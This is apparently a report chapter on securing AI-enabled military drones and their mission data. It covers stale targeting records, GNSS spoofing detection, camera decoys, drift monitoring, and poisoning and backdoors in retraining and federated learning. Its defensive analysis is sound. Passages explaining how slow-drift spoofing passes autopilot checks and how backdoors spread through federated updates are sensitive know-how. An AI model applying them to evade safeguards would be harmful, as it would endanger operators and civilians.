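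Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes sense day to day, since a missile launcher can move within hours, but it lets building records go out of date. If 2% of listed buildings change use each year, about 13% of the records (1 − 0.98⁷) will be wrong after seven years, or about 130 in a list of 1,000.

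The targeting systems flagged some records as out of date. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway, and that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Some staff had expected the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to spot old or conflicting data. It did not, although Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence of a malfunction. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by July.

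Planning software should leave an expired target entry out of the mission file until a named person has confirmed it from new evidence. A warning alone is a weak control because a hurried commander can dismiss it.

### Origin, date and expiry

Each entry in a mission file needs a recorded origin, an observation date and an expiry date. The observation date is when someone last saw the place, which may be years before someone last edited the record. In the Minab case, the later reviews could have made the record look recent even though its content was old.

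Expiry should not have the same effect on every entry. The periods below are illustrative.

| Entry | Expires after | What the planning software then does |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a parked vehicle | Hours | Removes the entry |
| Building listed as military | Months | Suspends the entry until someone confirms it |
| School, hospital or other restricted place | Never automatically | Keeps the restriction and requests a review |
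| Terrain images for navigation | A season, or heavy fighting | Warns the crew that map-matching may fail |

If restrictions expired in the same way as targets, a hospital would lose its protection simply because nobody had reviewed its entry.

An outdated file still has a valid digital signature, so the aircraft should store the version number of the last file it accepted and reject any older one. It should also reject expired files, using a clock that does not depend only on the satellite receiver, because a spoofed signal can carry a false time.

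The Los Angeles Times describes another inexpensive check, in which software compares an entry with public sources such as Google Maps and refers any mismatch to a person. This check could reveal a school at a site listed as a naval base. It fails if the public map is also out of date, so a match should not extend an entry's expiry date.

### A false report from mixed sources

Recent mission data can also be wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese commercial ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The case involved decision support, meaning software that helps staff interpret information, and not a drone.

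According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarises CNN's reporting, a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

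Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining military, commercial and open-source data. More data makes these systems more useful, but also gives an enemy more places to plant false information. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone did so here. The manifest may have been genuine, in which case checking its authenticity would not have caught the error. Readers needed to know which statements were observations and which were the chatbot's conclusions, and the second use of AI probably made the two harder to tell apart.

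The same thing could happen to a drone's object list if it combines an intercepted radio call, a social media post and a program's guess. Each entry should link to the original observations and mark every conclusion that came from software. Two entries confirm each other only if they come from different observations, so a chatbot's answer and a report based on it count as one source.

### Satellite navigation

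Staff can review mission data before take-off, but the drone has to check live readings by itself within a fraction of a second. A reading may be missing, inaccurate by accident or deliberately falsified, and these problems look different for each type of input.

| Input | Loss | Natural error | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Jamming | Signals reflected from buildings | Spoofing |
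| Visible-light camera | Darkness, thick fog, a covered lens | Glare, blur, snow | Decoys, patterns on objects |
| Thermal camera | Sensor failure | Ground as warm as the vehicle | Heated decoys |
| Inertial unit | Sensor failure | Error that grows with time | Outside disturbance of the sensor |
| Data link | Jamming, distance, terrain | Delayed or damaged messages | Forged or repeated commands |

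Jamming can reach tens of kilometres. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) uses recordings from Jammertest 2024, an outdoor trial at Bleik in Norway where organisers deliberately interfered with satellite navigation. At distances of up to 73 kilometres, the jamming was more than 24 decibels stronger than the satellite signal, or about 250 times as powerful. The organisers then began spoofing, which affected only some of the recorded positions, partly because the false signals were mostly weaker than the jamming.

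Receivers cannot always tell jamming from spoofing. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a field test in which cheap receivers generally recognised jamming well, but one receiver's accuracy fell to 50% under two kinds of jamming because it reported spoofing instead. This mistake matters little to a drone, which should stop using the receiver in either case. It is much worse for a receiver to report a false position as normal.

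Checks on signal strength and similar properties catch crude spoofing but not a careful imitation, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026). The survey lists cryptographic authentication of the satellite signal, which has limited availability for civilian users, as a defence against all types of spoofing. That claim is too strong, because a delayed copy of a genuine signal may still pass the check.

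### Cameras and thermal sensors

A blank camera image is easier to handle than a degraded one because software can detect that it is black or uniformly grey and report that the camera is unusable. In snow, the image can still look usable while the detector misses more objects, as in Lenhard and colleagues' computer-generated scenes. Thermal cameras also work less well at certain times, often around sunrise and sunset, when a parked vehicle may be about as warm as the ground.

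Decoys deceive the camera without any flaw in the model. An inflatable tank has the outline of a tank, and a detector that reports one is doing what its developers trained it to do. Researchers have also shown that patterns placed on an object can make a detector miss or misclassify it, even if nobody tampered with the training data. (A trigger learned in training, by contrast, works only on a poisoned model.)

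The effect of a pattern depends on its apparent size, the viewing angle and the light. Physical triggers worked less well than digital ones in traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues, which is some evidence of this. A laboratory result from a ground-level camera is therefore weak evidence about a drone 200 metres up, whether the supplier uses it to show that a threat is serious or that a defence works. Testers should photograph decoys and marked objects from the heights at which the drone will fly.

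A second type of sensor makes deception harder. An unheated decoy may look real in visible light but cold in a thermal image. Requiring both cameras to agree reduces false reports but misses more military objects. Take the earlier example of 100 military objects among 10,000, and suppose each camera's detector finds 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If their errors were independent, requiring agreement would cut false reports from 99 to about one, but it would also cut the number of military objects found from 90 to 81.

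Real errors are not independent, so the number of false reports would fall by less. A tractor with a warm engine, for example, may look like a truck in both cameras' images. The two cameras can also give conflicting results for a real moving vehicle because one image lags behind the other, and the comparison has to allow for the delay.

### Inertial sensors and data links

An inertial unit needs no outside signal, so radio jamming and spoofing do not affect it directly. Its weakness is that small errors accumulate. If it measures acceleration with a constant error a, the position error after t seconds is:

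position error = ½ × a × t²

A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the drone's estimated position 18 metres off after one minute and 450 metres off after five. The inertial unit is therefore good for checking a sudden jump in the satellite navigation position, but poor for checking the drone's position after a long flight.

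Drones routinely lose their data link near a jammer. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports that a small jammer disconnected a drone in 95% of 20 field trials within 50 metres. The jammer was off in the one exception, so the link apparently failed in all 19 other trials, if the figure counts partial responses as disconnections. In one trial the drone was in the air and landed. Landing in enemy territory would give the enemy the aircraft and its AI model, though it is a reasonable response over a test field.

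An authorised person can also send a valid command by accident. In June 2025, during a test near a US naval base in California, a drone boat suddenly switched to autonomous mode while a crewed boat was towing it. The drone boat capsized the towing boat and threw its captain into the water. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock, according to the passage from Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Authentication would not have blocked that message. The boats later received a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their mode. A drone could likewise be designed to stay in a safe mode unless two independent conditions hold, such as a confirmed command and a position inside the approved area.

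### How a drone tests a reading against its prediction

An autopilot constantly predicts its next position from its last position, speed and inertial readings. When a new satellite position arrives, the software compares the two:

score = (reading − prediction)² ÷ expected variance

The expected variance is the square of the error that the designers consider normal, and it includes uncertainty in both the prediction and the receiver. If the two uncertainties are independent, at 3 metres and 4 metres, the variance is 9 + 16 = 25 square metres and the expected error is 5 metres.

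| Difference | Score | Result with a limit of 6.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64 | Accept |
| 20 metres | 400 ÷ 25 = 16 | Reject |

The limit of 6.63 accepts 99% of genuine readings if their errors are normally distributed. It applies to one coordinate; the 99% limit for two coordinates tested together is 9.21. In this example, the drone rejects any difference above 5 × √6.63, or about 12.9 metres.

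PX4, a widely used autopilot, does something similar, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). It calculates a test ratio for each reading and ignores the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. A long run of rejections indicates spoofing or a faulty sensor. A single rejection does not justify aborting the flight, because a 99% limit also rejects one valid reading in a hundred, which would be three a minute at five readings a second.

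The test also depends on a realistic expected error. If the designers set it at 10 metres instead of 5, the 20-metre jump scores only 4 and passes. The expected error also grows by itself when the satellite signal disappears, because the drone has to rely on a prediction that becomes less accurate over time. If the uncertainty of that prediction rises from 3 to 12 metres, the variance becomes 144 + 16 = 160, and a 20-metre jump scores 2.5. The test is therefore least strict just after jamming, which is when the Jammertest organisers began spoofing. After an outage, the drone should match its camera view to a stored map, or use another independent reference, before it accepts satellite positions again.

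### Checks over time and independent references

A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one can pass every test. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that detectors of this kind respond well to sudden jumps but don't raise an alarm during slow drift until the accumulated error is large.

Checking many readings together can reveal a small, steady error that a single reading would not. A single difference of 4 metres scores only 0.64. But if 25 readings in a row differ from an independent prediction by an average of 4 metres in the same direction, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the readings' errors are independent of one another, the expected error of the average is 5 ÷ √25 = 1 metre, so the score is 4² ÷ 1² = 16, and the drone rejects the readings. This check works only if the prediction is independent of the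 readings. If the autopilot has already accepted the false positions, its prediction follows them and the difference shrinks.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested this in simulation with a real autopilot program. The autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm as the false position drifted. A separate monitor that examined the sequence of differences detected the attack in all 20 runs at each rate of drift. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, also found that a method that checks for changes over time outperformed conventional detectors.

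Drones in a group can compare their satellite positions with the distances they measure between one another. This exposes a single spoofed drone but not a false signal that shifts every drone's satellite position equally, because the distances between those positions still match the measured ones. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a detector based on such comparisons flagged 1.7% of these cases, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

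A spoofing transmitter is far closer than any satellite, so its signals reach each drone in a group slightly differently. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) simulated a test for spoofing based on this effect. The evidence for spoofing was about 123 times as strong for a 300-metre formation as for a 90-metre one. The method therefore works better for widely spaced groups, and a lone drone cannot use it.

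A lone drone needs a reference outside satellite navigation, such as recognisable landmarks, to check its position. When some drones had such references, Park and Yoo's software recovered the positions of the others with a median error of 0.39 metres, although the satellite positions had drifted by about 10 metres. Adding more references does not help if they fail together. In one simulation, shared errors at a rate of 10% cut detection from 100% to 17%.

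Errors shared by satellite navigation and its backup can be hard to spot. The Jammertest recordings include positions calculated from mobile phone masts and wireless networks using a crowdsourced database, some of whose contributors may have been under satellite-navigation attack. An assessor should therefore ask where a backup's reference data came from, as well as whether the backup uses different hardware.

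### What to do when inputs disagree

The drone often cannot determine why two inputs disagree. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that increasing complexity can make foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. The programme therefore has to define the drone's response before the flight, and that response should depend on which decision the doubtful input affects.

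| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| One satellite reading fails the test | Ignore it and continue on the prediction |
| Satellite position and landmarks disagree for several seconds | Navigate without the satellite receiver; withhold object positions from reports |
| The two cameras disagree about an object | Mark it as unidentified and show the operator both images |
| No trustworthy position, but a working link | Return control to the operator |
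| No trustworthy position and no link | Abort the mission by a planned procedure |

Withholding a decision usually does the least harm, because the drone can keep flying and look again from another angle. Returning control to a human works only if they have a link to the drone, enough time and each sensor's separate reading. An operator who sees a single merged position on the map cannot tell that two sensors disagree.

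A drone that aborts its mission must not rely on the input that caused the abort. If it detects possible spoofing and then flies home by satellite navigation, it may still be following the false signal. It should instead take a route it can navigate with its other sensors, or go to a landing area chosen in advance. On an armed drone, any unresolved disagreement about the target or its position should rule out a strike, and the software should treat an operator's silence as a refusal. The Atlantic Council also recommends that NATO maintain secondary systems and rehearse their use, and drone crews should do the same.

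### When stopping is dangerous

In May 2025, as the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately.

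The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats went idle. Anduril replied that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, and the Navy said the exercise was handled safely. We cannot conclude from these accounts that the check was too strict, because they do not specify which inputs the boats rejected or whether those inputs were wrong. They do show that idling, which the designers chose as the safe state, was unsafe when many boats did it at once.

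In another test two months later, a drone boat stalled off California and a second one hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault, as Reuters reported that August. A similar failure would be worse in the air, since a fixed-wing drone cannot stop mid-flight and a hovering one can stay up only as long as its battery lasts.

False rejection therefore has real costs, but so does false trust, as the accidental command to the towed boat showed a month after the boats went idle. A programme can compare the two. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flights encounter deception:

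| Setting | Honest flights aborted | Deceptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: aborts 5% of honest flights, misses 2% of deceptions | 47.5 | 1 |
| Lenient: aborts 0.5% of honest flights, misses 20% of deceptions | 4.75 | 10 |

The strict setting causes about 43 more needless aborts and prevents nine accepted deceptions. It is the better choice if accepting a deception does more than about five times as much harm as a needless abort. That condition is easily met when a position report might lead to a strike on a village, but the lenient setting may be better for a flight that only photographs empty fields.

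The programme can also set different limits for different decisions on the same flight. The reconnaissance drone might keep flying when its position is uncertain by 50 metres, but report an object's location only when the uncertainty is below 10 metres. This avoids most needless aborts and keeps doubtful positions out of reports. It also gives crews less reason to switch off the check, as they might if it kept ending good missions. Any override should require a named person and a written reason, and no override should be able to remove a restricted place from the mission file during a flight.

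## Monitoring, retraining and retirement

In-flight checks compare readings taken within seconds or minutes of one another, so they cannot show that images collected over a month no longer resemble the training data. Someone on the ground has to compare images from many flights, then decide whether to keep, restrict, retrain or withdraw the model.

### What changes after deployment

Changes in weather, terrain, equipment and the enemy affect the data in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies these shifts by which part of the data changes. When snow covers a truck, the image changes but the correct label does not. When a unit moves from the front to a town, each vehicle may look familiar, but fewer are military, so precision falls. When the enemy begins to carry troops in civilian pickups, the correct label changes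 even if the images stay the same. Software that examines images has a fair chance of detecting the snow but may miss the change in how the pickups are used.

### Detecting drift without the right answers

Monitoring in the field relies on substitutes for the right answers because, unlike the custodian during an acceptance test, nobody there knows where every vehicle is.

One substitute is to measure how unusual the images look. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on two others. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. They then tried three free software packages for detecting shifts in the images. Methods that judged one image at a time had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that compared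 groups of 16 to 64 images with the training data generally worked better, and larger groups helped. The collections differ in several ways at once, so the study cannot show which method would detect a single change such as snow.

A ground station can wait to collect a large group of images, since a season lasts months. But the images should come from different flights, because 64 consecutive frames cover about two seconds of the same field.

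Another substitute is the detector's own behaviour. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes nine copies of an image with slight changes in brightness, blur and the like, and measures whether the detector's boxes stay in place. The paper uses this score to pick the better of two detectors on each of 1,000 street scenes. The choice matched that of the F1 score 95% of the time, but this figure covers only the 130 images where both measures showed a clear difference between the detectors. For another pair of detectors, agreement was 73%. The detectors' average confidence, which is easier to monitor, agreed with the F1 score only 55% of the time, hardly better than chance.

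The box-stability score ignores class names, so a detector that consistently marks a civilian car as a military truck can score well. An image without boxes scores zero whether the field is empty or full of missed vehicles. People can use these methods to decide where to look, but they still have to label a random sample of recent images to measure recall and precision. The sample has to include images in which the detector reported nothing, since those may contain objects it missed.

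### The population stability index

A common measure of drift is the population stability index, which compares the share of each category now with its share in the training data:

index = sum over categories of (share now − training share) × ln(share now ÷ training share)

Suppose snow scenes made up 10% of the training data but make up 60% of this month's flights.

| Scene | Training share | Share now | Calculation | Contribution |
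|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 60% | 0.5 × ln 6 | 0.90 |
| No snow | 90% | 40% | −0.5 × ln 0.44 | 0.41 |

The index is about 1.3, far above the customary threshold for action of 0.25. By the same custom, a value below 0.10 means little change.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these levels have no statistical justification, because the effect of chance on the index depends on the number of categories and the amount of data. With two categories and a very large training set, a change is significant at the 5% level if the index times the number of flights exceeds 3.84. For 100 flights, the limit is therefore 0.038. About 17 snowy flights would reach it, but the customary alarm would not go off until there were about 30.

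With ten flights, the usual alarm is too sensitive. Three snowy flights would set it off, although chance produces three or more about 7% of the time. About 35% of the time, chance produces no snowy flights, and the index becomes infinite. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes this problem, which also occurs if the training data contained no snow. Ba recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence for such cases because it stays finite.

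An index of 1.3 shows that the input has changed, but a detector trained on 100,000 good snow images may still work well. After an alarm, people should therefore label a sample of snow scenes and measure recall on them, and commanders should restrict the drone's use in snow until they have the result. An index based on snow would also miss other changes, and would stay at zero if the enemy switched to civilian pickups.

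### Drift or attack?

As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance treats gradual change as more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change as more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a quick, large effect.

Many abrupt changes have innocent causes. The first snowfall can change a landscape overnight, and a camera update can swap two colours in every image. The guidance's first example of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, is also abrupt.

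Attacks can also be slow. A spoofed position can drift in small steps, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of training as a subject for future research. Other attacks may cause no visible change in the data. In an experiment on network traffic from connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found that none of the drift alarms coincided with samples that had deliberately falsified labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that fraudsters who imitate honest customers leave the input statistics unchanged. Neither study involved drones, but camouflage that makes a military truck look civilian works on the same principle.

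The rule can mislead even where abrupt changes are more likely than gradual ones to be attacks. Suppose 100 changes occur in a fleet in a year, and four are attacks. Three of the attacks are abrupt, as are 29 of the 96 innocent changes. An abrupt change is then about six times as likely as a gradual one to be an attack, but 29 of the 32 abrupt changes are innocent. A team that investigated only abrupt changes would also miss the one gradual attack.

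It is safer to restrict the affected use first, since that helps whatever the cause, and to copy the logs before anyone reinstalls software. The team can then investigate the possible causes, starting with those it can check fastest.

| Check | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Compare the hashes of the model, software, settings and mission files with the approved ones | A mismatch means tampering or an unrecorded update |
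| Run stored test images on the aircraft's computer | Different boxes point to the software or computer; identical boxes point to the camera or the scene |
| Compare several aircraft over the same area | A problem on one aircraft suggests a dirty lens or a faulty sensor |
| Compare the images with weather reports and flight logs | A match makes a natural cause more likely |
| Label a sample and sort the errors by class, place and source | Errors concentrated where they help the enemy suggest deception |

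Staff should not rule out an attack just because the weather could explain an alarm, since an enemy may choose the first snowfall to begin an attack. Security staff and model developers should therefore receive the alarm at the same time.

### How flight records can mislead the next model

Retraining on data from recent flights is the usual remedy for drift. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that Ukraine's platform provides constantly updated datasets for this purpose. But the enemy partly controls what the drones film. If it displays the same decoys for weeks and analysts label them as real, the next model is trained on false labels even though nobody has broken into a computer.

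Ordinary shortcuts can also distort the data. If a team uses the old detector's boxes as labels, and that detector finds 70 of 100 vehicles, the new detector learns to treat the other 30 as background. The same vehicles become harder to find with each round of retraining. Saving only the clips where the detector reported something has a similar effect, because vehicles in the other clips are never archived.

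Andreas Hellander, chief executive of Scaleout, a Swedish company that sells software for training AI across separate sites, described a more careful process in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. Software picks out uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects and changed conditions, and a person labels them. This saves a lot of searching, but an enemy can easily supply unfamiliar objects. The team should add a random sample of ordinary frames and limit how many images of any class can come from one place.

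Returned data should first go into quarantine, a separate store that no training program can read. Staff confirm which aircraft sent each file, compare the file with the flight log, check important objects against another source and label the images as carefully as the original set. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that poisoned data can enter retraining before the correct labels arrive. If analysts usually need two weeks to identify a decoy, a three-day quarantine is too short. For an urgent update, the team can release a small batch that two people have labelled independently.

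Testers must then evaluate the retrained model on new images collected separately, because images from the same returned footage could contain the same decoys. They must also repeat the old tests, because a new version might raise recall in snow from 55% to 80% but lower it in summer villages from 85% to 78%. In that case, it should replace the old version only in winter.

Some drones send no data back to their developers. The wreckage of the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no radio antennas, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). The developers of such a drone will not learn about its errors unless another aircraft films what it does.

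### Central retraining and federated learning

Central retraining brings all the footage to one archive, where a single team can check it. Some footage is too secret or too large to move. In federated learning, each base trains a copy of the model on its own footage and sends only the changed model to a server. The server averages the copies, usually giving more weight to bases with more images, and returns the result for another round. Suppose three bases with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images arrive at values of 2, 4 and 5 for one parameter:

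new value = 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4

Scaleout is studying this method for networks of drones and sensors under a NATO innovation programme, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026) compared central and federated training on drone images with seven classes of military object, divided among four simulated drones. The best detector reached an average precision of 73.2 with central training and 71.4 with federated training. Detectors trained on one drone's share alone averaged 46.7. Federated training lowered the result more for some classes, from 84.0 to 76.8 for rocket launchers and from 68.1 to 60.3 for radars.

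Federated training took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of two hours when each connection was limited to 600 kilobits per second. The experiment did not test what happens when a link drops out altogether, as a jammed one may. Four cloud servers stood in for the drones, and the researchers work for Sherpa.ai, which supplies the federated platform they used.

Keeping the footage at the base does not keep it entirely private, because a model trained on it carries traces of the images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried to reconstruct training images from model updates. Three detectors resisted the attack under normal training, but one of them, a small YOLO model, became vulnerable when participants trained it in a mode normally reserved for finished models. The study assumes that the server reads the updates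 but otherwise follows the rules, so its reassuring results do not cover a server that an intruder controls. Most of its authors work for Scaleout.

Poisoning is probably the greater danger, because the central team cannot see the images or labels. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that malicious updates can spread a backdoor through the whole system and that some backdoors persist after the attacker leaves. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) recommends authenticating each participant, verifying signed updates, screening for abnormal ones and testing the combined model on separate data before release.

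Secure aggregation, a privacy measure that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest, conflicts with one of these defences. It gives the server only the combined update, which protects each base's data but also prevents the server from identifying which base sent a poisoned change. Within a single army, inspecting each update is probably worth more, but allies who do not trust one another's servers may prefer to keep their updates private.

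Central training is the better choice for a combat drone if the links and secrecy rules permit it, because people can check the labels. Outside companies can still take part without receiving the footage. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a locked platform where they do this. With either method, retraining should happen on the ground. Hellander says uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems, and the acceptance results would no longer apply to the model in the air.

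### Delivering an update and taking it back

An update should contain the model, its score threshold, a list of the cameras and boards it works with, a version number and an expiry date. The programme signs these together so that nobody can combine an approved model with a different threshold. The aircraft verifies the signature before it installs anything.

The new version can first run in shadow mode, processing the same images as the old one without affecting the flight. Developers study the differences, then put the new version into use on a few aircraft, and later on more. If a fault appears on 2% of flights, 20 flights have only a 33% chance of revealing it, while 150 have a 95% chance. The first group should include every combination of camera and computer in the fleet, since Hellander considers safe updates across a mixed fleet one of the hardest practical problems.

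The aircraft should reject outdated models as it rejects outdated mission files. It can store the lowest permitted version number in protected memory that only allows the number to rise. This can prevent a rollback, a deliberate return to an earlier version. If version 12 turns out to miss vehicles but the aircraft no longer accepts version 11, the programme can sign the old model again as version 13, after checking that it does not bring back a security flaw. Keeping the previous model on board makes the change faster.

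A drone without a communications link cannot receive a model recall. Scaleout's software then continues with the last approved model, which keeps the system working but could leave a withdrawn model in use. The model's expiry date limits how long this can last. An expired model might still help an operator observe, but it should not select objects by itself.

### Responding to an incident

NSA lists incident response planning among the tasks for systems in operation but does not provide a plan. The programme has to decide in advance who may take a model out of service at any hour without asking its developers.

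Suppose a reviewer discovers that one labeller marked civilian pickups as military for three months. The provenance record identifies 4,000 affected images, the training logs show that versions 12 and 13 used them, and the update records list 60 aircraft that received those versions. The programme withdraws both versions and reissues the last unaffected one. Staff must also recheck every report those aircraft made with the faulty versions, because a false entry may remain on a target list after the model is withdrawn.

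If a signing key is stolen, the aircraft cannot safely accept a replacement that only the stolen key has signed. They therefore need a second trusted key from the start, with its private half stored elsewhere by the programme. Every release since the owner was last certain to control the stolen key must be checked again.

### When the enemy captures a drone

Russia left the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone unencrypted, and Ukrainian investigators found the same weakness in test drones they recovered intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

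Encryption helps little if the key is stored beside the data. A crew can load the key before take-off and keep it only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A brief power cut would then also leave the drone unable to read its maps, so it must be able to land without them. A remote command to erase the data also helps, but it needs a working link to the drone, and jamming may be the reason the drone was lost.

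After losing an aircraft, the unit should assume that the enemy has everything on board, even if the wreck probably burned. It should revoke the aircraft's keys, change any routes and object lists still in use, and warn the developers. The archive should quarantine all files that arrive under that aircraft's identity after the loss, since the enemy could use a recovered key to send false footage. If the unit gets the aircraft back, it should replace the storage and computer, because reinstalling the model may leave altered firmware in place.

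### Deleting data and keys at retirement

Before anyone reuses or discards a drive, NSA recommends overwriting the data, erasing the drive's memory blocks or performing a cryptographic erase, and refers to the US standards institute's guidelines for choosing among them. Overwriting can miss spare areas that a flash drive hides from the computer. Cryptographic erase destroys the encryption key instead of the data. Destroying a single 32-byte key can make five million 100-kilobyte frames, or 500 gigabytes, unreadable. This works only if the owner encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives in a backup.

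The programme should keep mission files, model versions, test results and logs, because investigators may need them years after a strike that harmed civilians. The owner should destroy the private signing keys but keep the public ones, which can still verify old records.

Deleting training footage does not remove what a model learned from it, and developers may have adapted the retired model for other aircraft. The owner must therefore use the bills of materials to find every system that still uses the model or its data, and name someone to receive warnings about those systems. Contractors should return or erase their copies and confirm this in writing, although an inspector can check only the drives that a contractor shows. A drone transferred to a training school or an ally needs the same erasure as one sent for scrap.

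## Combining the controls into one security programme

The data office samples labels, developers screen training images, a custodian runs the acceptance test and a crew verifies the mission file. Even if they all do this well, a faulty drone can still fly, because the tested model may not be the one on the aircraft, or everyone may assume that someone else has checked the camera's new firmware. An integrated programme closes these gaps with one shared record, a named owner for each item and acceptance gates between stages. It also has a test authority that does not report to the developer and a person with the power to stop the drone from being used.

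The record uses hashes to link each dataset to the models trained on it, the tests of those models and the aircraft that carry them. Kapusta and colleagues want an assurance case to gather similar evidence, from the provenance of training data to cybersecurity test reports. Staff can follow the links from a wrong label to the affected aircraft, or from an aircraft back to its training data. If a drone reports a farm trailer as a military truck, for example, investigators can look up the aircraft, find its model and check the test report, which might show that nobody had approved the model for use in snow. In that case, retraining would not prevent a repeat if the crew's orders did not reflect the restriction.

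### A winter model at each gate

The reconnaissance drone found only 56% of the military vehicles in its November test, so the programme grounds it for the winter. Commanders then ask for a version that works in snow, and the developers retrain the detector on new images.

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | A ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of use | New statement of use, data inventory, legal advice | Programme director | Nobody owns the winter test images |
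| Winter images | Provenance records, hashes, label sample | Quality officer outside the data office | More than four wrong class names in 1,000 |
| Outside parts | Signatures, bill of materials, comparison on stored frames | Security officer | An updated library has no known origin |
| Training | Log of data, code, settings and result; image screening | Security officer | One person changed the code without a second approval |
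| Acceptance test | Results for each condition on unseen flights | Head of the test authority | Recall below 85% in any requested condition |
| Release | The whole record, restrictions, withdrawal plan | Authorising official | No list of the aircraft that will receive the model |
| Installation | Signature, model hash, firmware version | Unit's technical officer | The camera firmware differs from the tested version |
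| Use | Labelled samples, drift alarms, incident reports | Duty officer | Recall drops below the limit, or nobody can explain an alarm |

Suppose the reviewers find six wrong class names in their sample of 1,000. The limit is four, so the quality officer rejects the set, even though the error rate is only 0.6%. The supplier corrects the set and the reviewers draw a new sample, which passes.

In the acceptance test, the model finds 540 of 600 military vehicles on snowy farmland (90%) and 246 of 300 in snowy villages (82%). The head of the test authority approves the model for farmland but refuses it for villages. If the commander objects, the authorising official settles the dispute and signs a written reason for the decision.

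In January, reviewers label a random sample from recent flights and find that recall on farmland has dropped to 71%. The duty officer suspends the model that afternoon, before anyone knows whether new camouflage, a faulty camera or sabotage caused the drop. This works only if the officer can suspend the model without permission from the developers or the commander who wants the flights.

### Why three checks can work like one

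Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the faults, or 0.1%.

Suppose one contractor labels the training images, the test images and the samples for monitoring, and its instructions tell labellers to mark a certain snow-covered trailer as a military truck. The detector learns the mistake, and both the acceptance test and the monitoring check count it as correct. The table shows what happens if a shared cause like this hides some faults from every check.

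| Faults hidden from all three checks | Missed by each check | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

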